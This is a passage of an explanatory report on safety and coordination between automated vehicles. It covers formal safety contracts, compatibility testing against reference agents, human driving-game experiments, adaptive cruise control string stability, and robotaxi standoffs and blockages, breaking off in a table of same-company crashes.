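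RSS can fail in the same way if each car believes that it has priority. With a half-second response time, each expects the other to start braking by 3.31 seconds, and the rules allow the other to keep accelerating until then. Neither car can tell that the other has failed to brake until the moment it can no longer stop in time itself. The duty to avoid accidents caused by others applies too late to help. Applying it earlier might even make things worse, because the definition allows a car to evade by accelerating or braking, and both cars could accelerate.

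A car that has priority can protect itself by not speeding up, which leaves it more time to detect that its assumption was wrong. At a steady 10 m/s, it could still stop as late as 5.17 seconds, by which time an accelerating car would already have crossed.

A car can sometimes safely rely on another car's braking. When two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, RSS defines the safe distance as the sum of both stopping distances. At 10 m/s each, with the same values as before, that is 14.8 + 14.8 = 29.6 m. Each car relies on the other to stop within its half of that distance, and must also stop within its own half. The calculation is wrong only when a car includes the other's braking and leaves out its own, without a shared rule that makes the other car responsible.

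### Contracts that make one car responsible

In *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) call a rule a "behavioural contract" if it states how an agent must behave, given certain behaviour by the others. If every agent keeps the contract, the whole group is safe. RSS is one such contract. Cai and colleagues designed another, in which each vehicle follows a ranked list of traffic rules and assumes that all the others follow the same list.

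Under these contracts, car A is safe if B complies, and B is safe if A complies. The induction over time keeps this from being circular, because what each car must do in the next moment depends only on what the other has done so far. A good contract also assigns the duty to brake to a particular car, so neither can assume that the other will do it.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, take this approach further by designing the driving software around the contract. Their method is "safe by construction", meaning the proof covers the rules that choose the car's speed, whereas RSS only limits what some other planner may do. Each car drives within its own free space, a stretch of its route that it can safely use, so the cars can't collide as long as their free spaces never overlap.

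Each manoeuvre has a cautious phase, in which the car can still stop before the junction, and a progress phase, in which it crosses. At a yield sign, a car may switch to the second phase only if:

*V* × *T* + *S* ≤ *D*

Here *D* is the approaching car's distance from the crossing point, *V* is the speed limit on its road, *T* is the time the yielding car needs to clear the junction, and *S* is the distance needed to stop from speed *V*. Even if the approaching car drives at the limit the whole time, it must still have room to stop once the yielding car is clear.

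It matters that the test uses the speed limit rather than the other car's current speed. If both cars in the 60 m example used the other's current speed of 10 m/s, each would calculate 10 × 4.99 + 8.3 = 58.2 m, which is less than 60 m, so both would go. With the speed limit, this can't happen if the roads have the same limit and the cars are equally far away. In the time one car takes to travel the 68.5 m needed to clear the zone, the other could travel at least as far at the limit, so both would fail the test and wait.

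At traffic lights, the car must be able to reach the junction before the light turns red and leave it before the crossing traffic gets a green light. At an all-way stop, the car stops, records the time, and goes once it has been waiting longest and the junction is empty.

Bozga and Sifakis prove that if all cars start in a safe state, they never collide or break the traffic rules that the model covers. They assume that every car perceives its surroundings accurately and follows their driving policies. They also assume that stretches of ordinary road separate the junctions, that a car at the entrance to a junction can see all of it, and that speed limits do not rise as a car approaches. The software must also update quickly enough, which in one of their examples means at least every 0.2 seconds. They have not yet tested the design in simulation.

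Full visibility is the hardest of these conditions to meet in a city, because buildings and parked lorries block the view. A proof can still be useful there because it gives engineers a list of conditions to check, but it doesn't show how the cars behave when a condition isn't met.

### Avoiding collisions and getting across

These theorems guarantee safety, meaning that the cars never collide. They don't guarantee liveness, meaning that every car eventually crosses, because cars that stay parked also satisfy RSS.

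Safety and liveness need different kinds of proof. A collision happens at a definite moment, so an engineer can prove safety by showing that no single step can lead to one. Even a long recording of two waiting cars can't prove that they will wait forever, because one of them could always move in the next second. To prove liveness, an engineer has to show that some quantity, such as the number of cars ahead in the queue, keeps shrinking and that ties always end.

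At Bozga and Sifakis's all-way stop, a car may go only if it stopped strictly earlier than every other waiting car. If two cars stop at exactly the same time, neither qualifies, so Bozga and Sifakis exclude ties and suggest adding a fixed order of priority between the entrances. With that order, one of the waiting cars always has the right to go. A newcomer can't go before a car that stopped earlier, so every car gets its turn, as long as each one goes when allowed and has a clear exit.

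Real clocks and sensors are imprecise, so each car can calculate that it stopped a tenth of a second before the other, and both then qualify to go first. The fixed order applies only when the cars detect a tie, so they would also need to treat nearly equal times as ties and use the same threshold for "nearly equal". Messages between the cars could settle this if both supported the same protocol.

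A yield sign gives no such guarantee of a turn. A car accelerating from rest at 1.5 m/s² takes 3.4 seconds to cover the 8.5 m needed to clear the zone. If the speed limit on the main road is 13 m/s, the test above lets the car go only when the nearest approaching car is at least 58 m away. Cars were 50 m apart on the ring roads where one stream of traffic captured the junction, so a car waiting there would be safe but would never cross.

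Wider safety margins lengthen the gap that a waiting car needs, and Bozga and Sifakis warn that an overcautious autopilot may cause deadlocks.

### Safe with the reference car, unsafe together

Contracts require companies to agree on a rule before their cars reach the road. Li and colleagues at ETH Zurich doubt this is realistic. They count 26 companies with permits to test automated vehicles in California. Companies keep their designs confidential, and one software update can change two million vehicles overnight.

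A regulator could instead publish one or more reference agents, which the researchers call the seed, and have each company test its own car against them. Regulators already do something similar. Under UN Regulation 157, an automated lane-keeping system has to cope with scripted manoeuvres in which another vehicle cuts in. But two cars that each pass the test against the reference agents can still be unsafe with each other.

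The researchers' simplest example uses points in a plane. A group of points counts as safe if no two are more than, say, 10 m apart. The reference is a single point, and a developer may place a new point anywhere within 10 m of it. One developer places a point 8 m west of the reference, and another places one 8 m east. Each new point is safe with the reference, but the two are 16 m apart, so the whole group is unsafe.

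In the second example, a line of cars travels at the same speed with equal gaps, but the cars differ in how hard they brake and how quickly they react. Suppose the speed is 20 m/s and each gap is 20 m. The reference car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². Car A reacts in 0.6 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². Car B reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s².

| In front | Behind | Room to stop | Distance the rear car needs | Spare |
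|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | A | 53.3 m | 52.0 m | 1.3 m |
| A | Reference | 60.0 m | 43.3 m | 16.7 m |
| Reference | B | 53.3 m | 35.0 m | 18.3 m |
| B | Reference | 45.0 m | 43.3 m | 1.7 m |
| B | A | 45.0 m | 52.0 m | −7.0 m |

*Room to stop is the gap plus the front car's braking distance.*

Cars A and B both pass when tested with the reference car, whether in front of it or behind it, and each is also safe with a copy of itself. But if A follows B and B brakes hard, A hits B at about 8.4 m/s. Neither car is faulty. The reference car was close to its limit with each of them, and the two small margins together are too small to prevent the collision.

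Theorem 1 of the paper shows when this happens. A compatible set is a group of agents that are safe in any combination, including several copies of the same one. The set is maximal if adding any other agent would make some combination unsafe. By the theorem, an agent passes with the reference exactly when it belongs to at least one maximal set that contains the reference. The agents that pass are all safe together only if there is just one such set.

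An agent that passes the test forms a compatible set with the reference, and adding compatible agents until no more fit produces a maximal set that includes it. Conversely, every member of such a set passes, because any part of a compatible set is compatible. If two different maximal sets exist, at least one member of the first can't join the second, even though it and every member of the second have passed the test.

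Each maximal set is like a convention. Suppose the reference car at a crossing gives way to everyone and sets off only when the other car has gone or has stood still for a while. A car that yields to the right would pass a safety test against this reference car, and so would one that yields to the left. When those two cars meet, both wait if each has the other on the side it yields to, and both go if their positions are swapped.

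Li and colleagues found a similar split among simulated warehouse robots moving through corridors on a grid. Each robot stopped if another robot was in certain nearby squares. The designs differed only in which of eight squares these were, which gave 256 designs. Only 38 worked reliably with copies of themselves, without collisions or long delays. Of these, 18 yielded to the left, 16 to the right and 4 to both sides. Robots that yielded to the left always eventually collided with robots that yielded to the right. The largest group in which every design worked with every other had only five members.

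These robots are simple, and the share of designs that clash can't be used to estimate how often commercial cars would. But the result shows that testing a design against copies of itself has the same limits for fixed rules as for driving learned through self-play.

### A stricter test and its limits

One proposal is to admit only "future-proof" agents, which are safe with the reference and with every compatible group that the reference could belong to. These are the agents that appear in all the maximal sets, so their safety doesn't depend on which convention the others adopt.

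In the line of cars, a future-proof car brakes no harder than the hardest-braking reference car. It also needs no more distance to stop than the slowest-stopping reference car, unless it could safely follow a car with the strongest brakes that any car might have. Car A now fails because it needs 52.0 m to stop, compared with 43.3 m for the reference, and Car B fails because it brakes too hard.

RSS has a rule similar to rejecting a car for having better brakes, odd as that may seem, because its proof depends on no car braking harder than *B*. A car could keep strong brakes and limit how hard it uses them when someone is close behind. It might then hit something in front that it could have avoided by braking harder, but this example doesn't include such obstacles.

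Adding reference agents makes the test harder to pass but lets more designs qualify as future-proof. For points on a line, again with a limit of 10 m, if the only reference is at 0, points from −10 to 10 are safe with it, but only a point at exactly 0 is future-proof. With a second reference at 10, only points from 0 to 10 are safe with both. These are all within 10 m of one another, so they are all future-proof. The second reference restricts every design to the same side of 0, much as a traffic law requires everyone to drive on the same side of the road.

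Choosing good references is hard. In the warehouse, with one particular robot as the first reference, adding a second made only those two designs future-proof, while adding a different one instead made five designs future-proof. Li and colleagues could write down the exact requirements for the line of cars, but they say such a formula is usually unavailable for more complex agents, and they leave the choice of references as an open problem.

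The tests also have to record enough detail. In the warehouse, each test recorded only whether a collision or timeout occurred. All the robots that passed therefore had identical results, so no reliable test could admit any of them unless the references allowed only one convention. Recording the robots' full paths might distinguish them. For the line of cars, measuring the smallest gap in each test was enough.

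A car that has passed the tests can also later stop being future-proof, because the theory assumes a fixed range of possible designs. A newly invented kind of car may be safe with the references but unsafe with a car that was previously future-proof. Regulators would have to keep adding references as designs changed, and presumably retest older cars.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, November 2026) proves a limit on any scheme that certifies agents one at a time. The paper is about software agents that run programs and send messages, not cars. In its example, one agent only sends a number, and another does something dangerous only if it receives its own secret number. Each is safe alone, and the pair is unsafe only if the numbers match.

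The proofs show that no list of approved agents can be drawn up so that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on it. A sender and a receiver are safe together if their numbers differ, so every sender and every receiver would have to be on the list. But the list would then also include both agents in each matching pair, and those pairs are unsafe.

Certification is still possible, because a list of approved cars can be stricter than it needs to be. Leaving out all the receivers would make every approved pair safe, but it would also reject many harmless combinations. Contracts and future-proof tests can likewise exclude cars that would be safe with most of the traffic they met.

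### What the current standard requires

The industry standard closest to these questions is IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE (2022) published in April 2022 and still lists as active. It requires developers designing a car's safety model to consider a minimum set of reasonable assumptions about how other road users may move. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not cover errors in prediction and perception, and it does not guarantee safety in all scenarios.

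Li and colleagues call the standard a step towards covering interaction between cars, but note that it doesn't specify how the car itself should behave or how to test whether it conforms. It also doesn't guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe together.

The working group has extended the standard but not yet fully replaced it. In a May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, which adds scenarios and types of road user, with a formal reissue planned for that summer. A separate guide to applying the standard, IEEE 3321, dates from April 2025. A longer list of shared assumptions could prevent some bad forecasts, such as underestimating how hard another car might accelerate, but two cars could still share every assumption on the list and each conclude that the other should brake.

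## Experiments with people and with real cars

Experiments can check some of the assumptions behind simulations and proofs about how drivers respond to one another. Designers of safety layers often assume that having a backup doesn't change how a driver behaves. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested this by having 300 people play Chicken with small robot cars.

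### A driving game with automatic braking and steering

The cars were about 6.5 cm long, and each player drove one over the internet using the view from its camera. Two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road and drove towards each other. To let the other past, a driver had to leave the road, which cut the car's speed by 75%. Each player could earn up to $1.50 per round. The amount fell steadily with time, and a player who crashed or took longer than 30 seconds earned nothing.

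Each pair played ten rounds together, so they could share the cost by taking turns to give way, a form of reciprocity. The researchers compared four versions of the cars:

- Manual cars only warned the driver of an obstacle ahead.
- Cars with automatic braking also stopped once, at a fixed distance from the obstacle.
- Cars with automatic steering swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver hadn't.
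- Cars with both aids stopped once, then slowed by 75% and swerved if the driver kept going.

Half the pairs could also send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" All players knew which aids both cars had. Fifteen pairs played each of the eight combinations, and another 30 pairs took part in a follow-up test.

| Cars | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages |
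|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both aids | 5.3% | 5.3% |

*Share of rounds in which a driver gave way as part of taking turns, from Shirado and colleagues.*

With manual cars and no messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds, and the cars crashed in 10.7%. Automatic braking raised the rate of giving way to 48.6%, with no clear change in crashes. Automatic steering lowered that rate to 4.7% and also reduced crashes, although a car returning to the road could still hit the other from the side.

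A player who wanted to give way had to do it slowly and from far enough away for the other to notice and keep going. Automatic braking slowed both cars, which gave the players more time to settle who would go first. But with automatic steering, players drove faster, and about 97% of the time they were still on the road when the warning came. Even when one player did move aside early, the other had little time to benefit.

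Players with automatic steering also communicated less. They sent at least one message 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for players with manual cars. They had often passed each other before a message could arrive.

### Were the drivers worse off?

Automatic steering also meant that two drivers who met head-on lost a little time instead of crashing. If that loss is no greater than the loss from leaving the road deliberately, driving straight on is at least as good as giving way, whatever the other driver does.

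Shirado and colleagues call the new game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would do better by cooperating, but the payments fit that description poorly. Players with automatic steering finished 2.5 seconds sooner than those with manual cars and earned 12.5 cents more per round. They earned more than even the players in other versions who successfully took turns. Automatic steering had removed most of the need to take turns, so losing reciprocity didn't cost them money or make them less safe.

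The cars with both aids give a better test of whether assistance discourages cooperation for other reasons. Their automatic swerve delayed a car more than a deliberate one did, so pairs would have earned most by taking turns. When pairs could send messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, far less often than with manual cars or automatic braking alone. But without messages, they took turns as often as drivers of manual cars. The evidence for a wider effect therefore comes mainly from the pairs that could send messages, and there were only 15 such pairs in each group.

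In the follow-up test, the researchers switched off automatic steering for 15 pairs after five rounds. Those players kept driving much as before, with no significant rise in how often one player gave way. Five rounds and 15 pairs are too few to show whether the old habits would have returned later.

### What a backup does to the choice at a crossing

A safety layer could change the choice at a crossing in the same way, by reducing the loss when both cars go. In the earlier table, a collision counted as a loss of 1,000 seconds, so a car should go only if the other had less than about a 0.5% chance of going. If reliable emergency braking turned that collision into a six-second delay, the expected loss from going would be 6*p*, where *p* is again the probability that the other car goes. The expected loss from waiting would still be 5 − 2*p*, so going would be better whenever *p* was below 5/8,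 or 62.5%. A planner that relies on its safety layer would therefore go in many encounters where it should have waited, and the layer would have to intervene far more often. If the delay were less than three seconds, the planner should always go, much like the players with automatic steering. Engineers can avoid this by penalising the planner almost as heavily for an emergency stop as for a crash.

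The experiment also suggests that a car should give way early enough for others to see that it is yielding. A planner that slows the car 40 m from the conflict zone gives the other car time to go first, but if it waits and makes an emergency stop at the edge of the zone, the other car may already have started braking too.

These lessons about incentives and timing apply to fully automated cars better than the measured percentages do. The players drove toy cars head-on along one road, and software can lose social habits only if its designers or its training gave it some. The players also met the same partner ten times. Two robotaxis may never meet again, but two companies' fleets could meet thousands of times, so each company's software might learn how the other's behaves.

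### Walkers who anticipate one another

Mutual anticipation can also create order, as when two crowds walk through each other. Hisashi Murakami and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2021, in which two groups of students walked towards each other on a path about 9 m long (Greenwood, 2021, *If you look at your phone while walking*). The students formed lanes almost at once, because others followed whoever found a way through at the front.

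The researchers then asked three of the students to do simple sums on their phones as they walked. When the three were at the front of their group, the whole group slowed sharply and the lanes took longer to form, but nothing changed when they were at the back. The distracted students took large sideways steps or dodged abruptly, and the people around them also began to walk less smoothly.

Yirka (2021), in *Experiments show distracted pedestrians can slow people behind them*, reports that each group had 27 people, so three people out of 54 were enough to disturb everyone. Position mattered because people at the front have to work out a path with whoever is coming towards them, while those further back can follow the person ahead.

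A later experiment with pairs suggests that the phone users had caused trouble by how they moved, although the researchers first suspected the cause was that others couldn't see where they were looking. *Spontaneous behavioral coordination between pedestrians emerges through mutual anticipation* (Murakami, Tomaru and colleagues, 2022) found that two people approaching each other adjusted their speed and angle together until they had passed. Distracting one of them weakened this coordination, but hiding their gaze did not.

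That is encouraging for driverless cars, which have no driver to make eye contact, because their movements might be enough to show what they will do. But a car gives fewer cues than a person, who can turn their head or shoulders before changing direction. At a crossing, most of the information has to come from the car's speed.

Anticipation sometimes fails between people as well. Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015), in *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, recorded 17 pairs of walkers and studied the case in which two people step the same way while trying to avoid each other. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, measured how often this happened among 45 pairs. The walkers had to stay on a centre line except in a short zone in the middle, where they could step to either side.

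Both walkers moved to the same side at nearly the same time in 9.2% of trials when the zone was 20 cm long, and in 8.3% when it was 80 cm long. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary pavements, because the researchers chose short zones after people in pilot trials avoided each other too easily in zones of 140 and 200 cm.

In the trials without hesitation, the two walkers' heads pointed in more clearly different directions during the last 0.3 to 0.4 seconds before one of them stepped aside. The researchers didn't control the walkers' head movements, so this difference doesn't prove that those movements prevented hesitation. But it fits the idea that people avoid each other more smoothly when each can see early which way the other will go.

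Murakami's distracted walkers resemble a car that relies on its safety layer, because they reacted late and abruptly, which made them hard for others to predict. But the comparison is limited, because a walker can stop within a step and bumping into someone rarely causes much harm. People also differ in pace and stride, which probably helps them break ties that two copies of one planner might not break.

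### Chicken, from a board game to a real vehicle

Researchers have also tested whether people play the version of Chicken in which two players approach a crossing square by square. In the board game by Camara and colleagues, eight pairs played three games after being told only to cross quickly and avoid a collision. They then played three more for chocolate. The first player across received two pieces and the second received one, but neither received any if they collided.

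Players collided more often when they could win chocolate, even though a player who gave way was sure of a piece if the other went first. In both versions of the board game, their moves were consistent with caring more about saving time than avoiding a crash. The researchers suggest that people treated the game as a contest, which makes it a poor measure of how they would behave in traffic.

People were somewhat more cautious in virtual reality than in the earlier laboratory games. Camara, Dickinson and Merat (2019), in *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, found that people valued avoiding a collision with a simulated car about eight times as much as saving 0.02 seconds. That still equates a crash with a delay of about 0.16 seconds, which can't be how people value their safety on a street. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game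 theoretic autonomous vehicle*, also found that people crossed more cautiously than in the laboratory games. In some scenarios, most did not expect the car to stop.

The same paper describes trials of driverless minibuses in European cities, in which the vehicles stopped whenever a pedestrian stepped in front of them. After a few days, some people began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours. People can therefore learn to exploit a vehicle that always yields, although this rate is far from the gridlock that some commentators have imagined.

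Soni and Fox tested the game on a real automated vehicle that carries one passenger. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times. Whenever a participant and the vehicle were on course to collide, the vehicle chose every half second between full speed and half speed, using the probabilities from the game's equilibrium. Its top speed was 0.2 m/s, so participants had to take small steps to match its speed. A passenger held a switch that stopped the vehicle when released.

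At distances between 4 m and 1 m, pedestrians yielded about as often as the model predicts, and more often as they got closer. Within the last metre, nearly all of them yielded, whereas the model predicts that about half would. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle won 43%. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, so these figures don't show who would usually win.

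The pedestrians' choices fitted a collision penalty of only 3 seconds, while the vehicle's software used 100 seconds for both sides. Its model of the pedestrians was therefore wrong, and probably predicted more caution than they showed. Two companies' planners could mispredict each other in the same way if each used its own penalties to model the other.

The figure was probably low partly because nobody expected to get hurt. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person at the switch and would have been less aggressive without this protection. Three people are weak evidence on their own, but they responded to a backup much as the drivers with automatic steering did.

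The experiment shows that a real vehicle can use a randomised strategy among people at very low speed, but not how two vehicles using it would fare against each other. A company would also have trouble justifying the strategy's built-in collision risk at 10 m/s.

### Braking that grows down a line of cars

Tests of adaptive cruise control in ordinary cars come closer to fully automated traffic, because software controls the cars' speed. The system keeps a set gap to the vehicle in front. Engineers call a line of such cars string stable if a small slowdown at the front shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if the slowdown can grow. In an unstable line, light braking at the front can cause a traffic jam further back.

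Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. They drove each car behind a lead vehicle that changed speed in set patterns, recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving in total, and fitted an equation to each car's responses:

Acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − standstill gap − *h* × speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of car in front − own speed)

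Here *h* is the time gap that the system tries to keep. The car corrects errors in its gap more strongly when *k*₁ is large, and matches the speed of the car in front more strongly when *k*₂ is large. If the car responds without delay, the equation implies that slowdowns never grow from one car to the next only if:

*k*₁*h*² + 2*k*₂*h* ≥ 2

The fitted values for the seven cars, each at its shortest and longest following setting, give results between about 0.3 and 0.9, all well below 2. In their own analysis, which includes sensor delay, the researchers found every car unstable at both settings. Delay makes the condition harder to meet because a car that reacts late has already come too close and must slow down more than the car in front did.

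To check the result on the road, the researchers drove seven identical cars in a line behind a lead vehicle at 50 mph (80 km/h). The lead vehicle slowed by 6 mph. Each car behind it braked harder than the one ahead, and by the end of the line the slowdown had grown to 25 mph. The last car dropped below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and left the human driver in charge. The fitted equation had predicted a slowdown of only about 21 mph.

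A slowdown that grows from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars grows by an average of about 23% per car. At that rate, the first follower would slow by about 7.4 mph when the leader slowed by 6, a difference few passengers would notice. The growth matters only when many cars add to it in turn, so a manufacturer that tests its car behind a single leader could miss it.

Longer gaps help, but they reduce how many cars a road can carry. If the car model used in the eight-car test responded as it does at its shortest setting, 0.8 seconds, but with no delay, it would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to be stable. At its longest setting, about two seconds, the fitted responses are also weaker, and a simulated line of cars remained unstable, although the slowdown grew much more gradually.

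Measurements from these tests are evidence that cars can each follow the vehicle ahead as intended and still be unstable as a group. The tests took place on open roads, not at intersections. The instability doesn't come from mutual anticipation, because cruise control reacts to the car in front without estimating what that car predicts it will do. Only one of the seven car models was tested in a long line of cars, and the conclusions about the other six depend on the fitted equations.

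Fully automated cars could do better because many have sensors that can detect traffic beyond the car ahead, and their planners can start braking before the gap has shrunk. But if similar delays occur in a queue at a junction, then when the first car brakes for another at the conflict zone, each car behind may brake harder than the one in front, which increases the risk of a rear-end crash.

The results also don't show that cruise control makes traffic worse than human driving, which produces its own jams without an obvious cause. Gunter and colleagues left that comparison for later work. An earlier paper, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), found that a 2015 electric car was also string unstable, but its simulations suggested that moderately long lines of the car could still damp some disturbances.

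One car can also steady the others if it follows a different rule. In an earlier circular-track experiment by Raphael Stern and colleagues, a single automated car removed the stop-and-go waves.

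## What has happened between self-driving cars on public roads

Robotaxis from the same or rival companies now meet by chance on public streets. Nearly everything the public knows about these meetings comes from bystanders' videos, company statements and crash reports. These rarely include the predictions that the cars acted on, so anyone trying to explain an encounter has to infer them from how the cars moved.

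### Three standoffs on video

The clearest case at an intersection involves two Waymos in Miami Beach. In August 2026, Miami New Times described a 21-second video of them standing motionless near Fifth Street and Alton Road while traffic builds up behind one of them. The person filming says both are trying to turn. The standoff ends when one car turns right. The date of the incident is unclear, and Waymo did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions.

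Miscoordination is probably the best explanation for the scene, which looks like two copies of one planner each waiting for the other until some small difference lets one go. The only evidence for this is how the scene looks. The video begins after the cars have stopped, so one of them could have been waiting for a pedestrian, a gap in other traffic or advice from a remote employee.

Two months later, cars from three companies blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars along both sides. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) calls it the first three-way showdown on film, after earlier "duels" between two cars.

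Accounts differ on which car tried to give way. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") reports that a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab were heading in the same direction when a Zoox came towards them. The Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car, and the Waymo had taken the middle of the road. The Zoox edged backwards, apparently to make room, until a parked car blocked it. The Waymo kept closing in, although there seemed to be room to pass. The video ends before the cars get free. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports that the Waymo kept inching forward, but says that the Cybercab reversed, going back and forth several times without breaking the deadlock.

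The fault differs between these versions. If the Zoox reversed, it was yielding while the Waymo advanced, so the cars had in effect settled who should go first. The problem came afterwards, when the Waymo followed the Zoox instead of passing it. One viewer guessed that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and was following it as it would a car ahead. The Zoox is box-shaped and looks much the same from either end. If the guess is right, the cause was an error of perception.

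If the Cybercab kept going back and forth, its behavior is closer to that of the simulated adaptive cars that switched between yielding and advancing as each revised its estimate of the other. The full video should show which car reversed, but only the companies' logs could show why.

The street also made yielding harder. A car can give way at a crossing by stopping, but a car that stops partway along a single lane between parked cars is still in the way. The conflict zone is as long as the row of parked cars, so the car has to back out or pull into a gap. A planner that can yield only by stopping will get stuck here even if it predicts the other car perfectly.

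The best-known standoff was mostly the aftermath of a collision. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video from 6 December 2025 of three Waymos blocking a dead-end street and keeping residents from driving out. Two of them appear to have hit each other, and the third, coming the other way, appears to have stopped when it detected them. A second clip shows a Waymo employee arriving to deal with the cars.

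Waymo explained a standoff in San Francisco by saying that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral*). One of the two was apparently pulling out of a driveway (Zhou, 2025, *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*).

The third car therefore faced a blocked road and had nothing to negotiate. Mutual anticipation could only have contributed in the seconds before the contact, when two cars, presumably running the same software, were manoeuvring in one small space. Waymo's statement doesn't include what either car predicted the other would do.

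### When many cars stop at once

A cautious stop by one car can lead to a crash between others, although it is often harmless because drivers can go around it. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), four vehicles got around it in the next 2 minutes and 18 seconds. The fifth missed the Waymo but hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

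Self-driving cars obstruct other drivers much more when dozens stop together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that the choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots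 in waves.

The figure of 7,000 includes only successful crossings. Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long, and even a small share could block a lot of streets. If one car had stalled for every hundred that crossed, 70 would have stalled.

Requests for help also slow one another down, because all the cars depend on the same staff. Suppose a company has 30 remote assistants and each request takes two minutes, so together they can answer 15 a minute. At 14 requests a minute, they keep up. At 20 a minute, five more cars join the queue every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to stop will wait ten minutes. An increase of less than half in the number of requests has turned a short pause into a long obstruction. (These numbers are only an illustration, since Waymo's account doesn't give its own.)

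A system like this can work well for years if cars usually need help at different times. In a power cut, every car in the area meets the same unusual situation within minutes, so many may need help at once. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

Stopped cars can also trap one another. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis in images of the power cut were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that staff might have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. In a line of 20 stopped cars, only the one at the front may be able to move, so a staff member who answers requests in the order they arrived could spend half an hour advising cars that have nowhere to go. Smith is speculating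 about the cause, and also suggests that the cars may have lost their wireless connections or rejected the advice they received.

Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars word of regional power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. The cars should then request fewer checks from staff, which is probably more effective than hiring enough staff for the worst day of the year. But the checks were there for safety, and with fewer of them the cars make more decisions without human review at intersections that have temporarily become four-way stops.

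San Francisco had another large blockage on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos were stranded in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of power, and some stood idle so long that tow trucks had to remove them. One passenger described a long row of Waymos with no ordinary cars among them.

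The congestion in this case probably began with the crowds, who were leaving at the same time while the bridge was closed. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" for disrupting its cars. Many people in the area also reported losing mobile phone service, and the engineer Phil Koopman told the broadcaster that a car without communications can't get help. Koopman said Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, so they could not free 100 stuck cars at once even with a good connection. It is unclear from the reports how much of the jam the Waymos caused.

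In both blockages, the cars were mostly waiting for remote staff, a connection or the vehicle in front to move. Predicting one another better would have freed few of them, so neither blockage is good evidence that the cars were stuck because they were anticipating one another. The blockages do show on real streets that a rule such as stopping to ask for help can be safe for one car and still fail when many cars follow it at once. A rule also failed this way in simulation, when one stream of traffic took over a junction.

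### Collisions between two cars from one company

More direct evidence would be a collision in which two automated cars each entered an intersection expecting the other to yield. A handful of web searches for collisions between two Waymos, or between two cars from Cruise, a former robotaxi company owned by General Motors, found no such case. The searches did not cover the full federal data file or California's individual crash reports, and no search for collisions between different companies' cars was completed.

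Those records are large and could still contain a case. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order (SGO). Platform Aeronaut's online index, *SGO Crash Reports*, lists 2,686 federal reports that match vehicles it tracks, including some with driver-assistance systems. The California DMV (2026) had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026 under its own rule for companies that test automated vehicles.

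The searches found several crashes between two cars from the same company. *Incident 182* in the AI Incident Database describes the earliest. Waymo (2025) mentions another in the release notes to its crash data, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* covers the most recent.

| Crash | What happened | Were both cars driving themselves and moving by choice? |
|---|---|---|
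| San Francisco, June 2018 | A self-driving Cruise car and a Cruise car with a human driver collided | No, an employee was driving one |
| Waymo case 30270-9987, in data to March 2025 | One crash report covered two Waymos | No, one was in a parking space |
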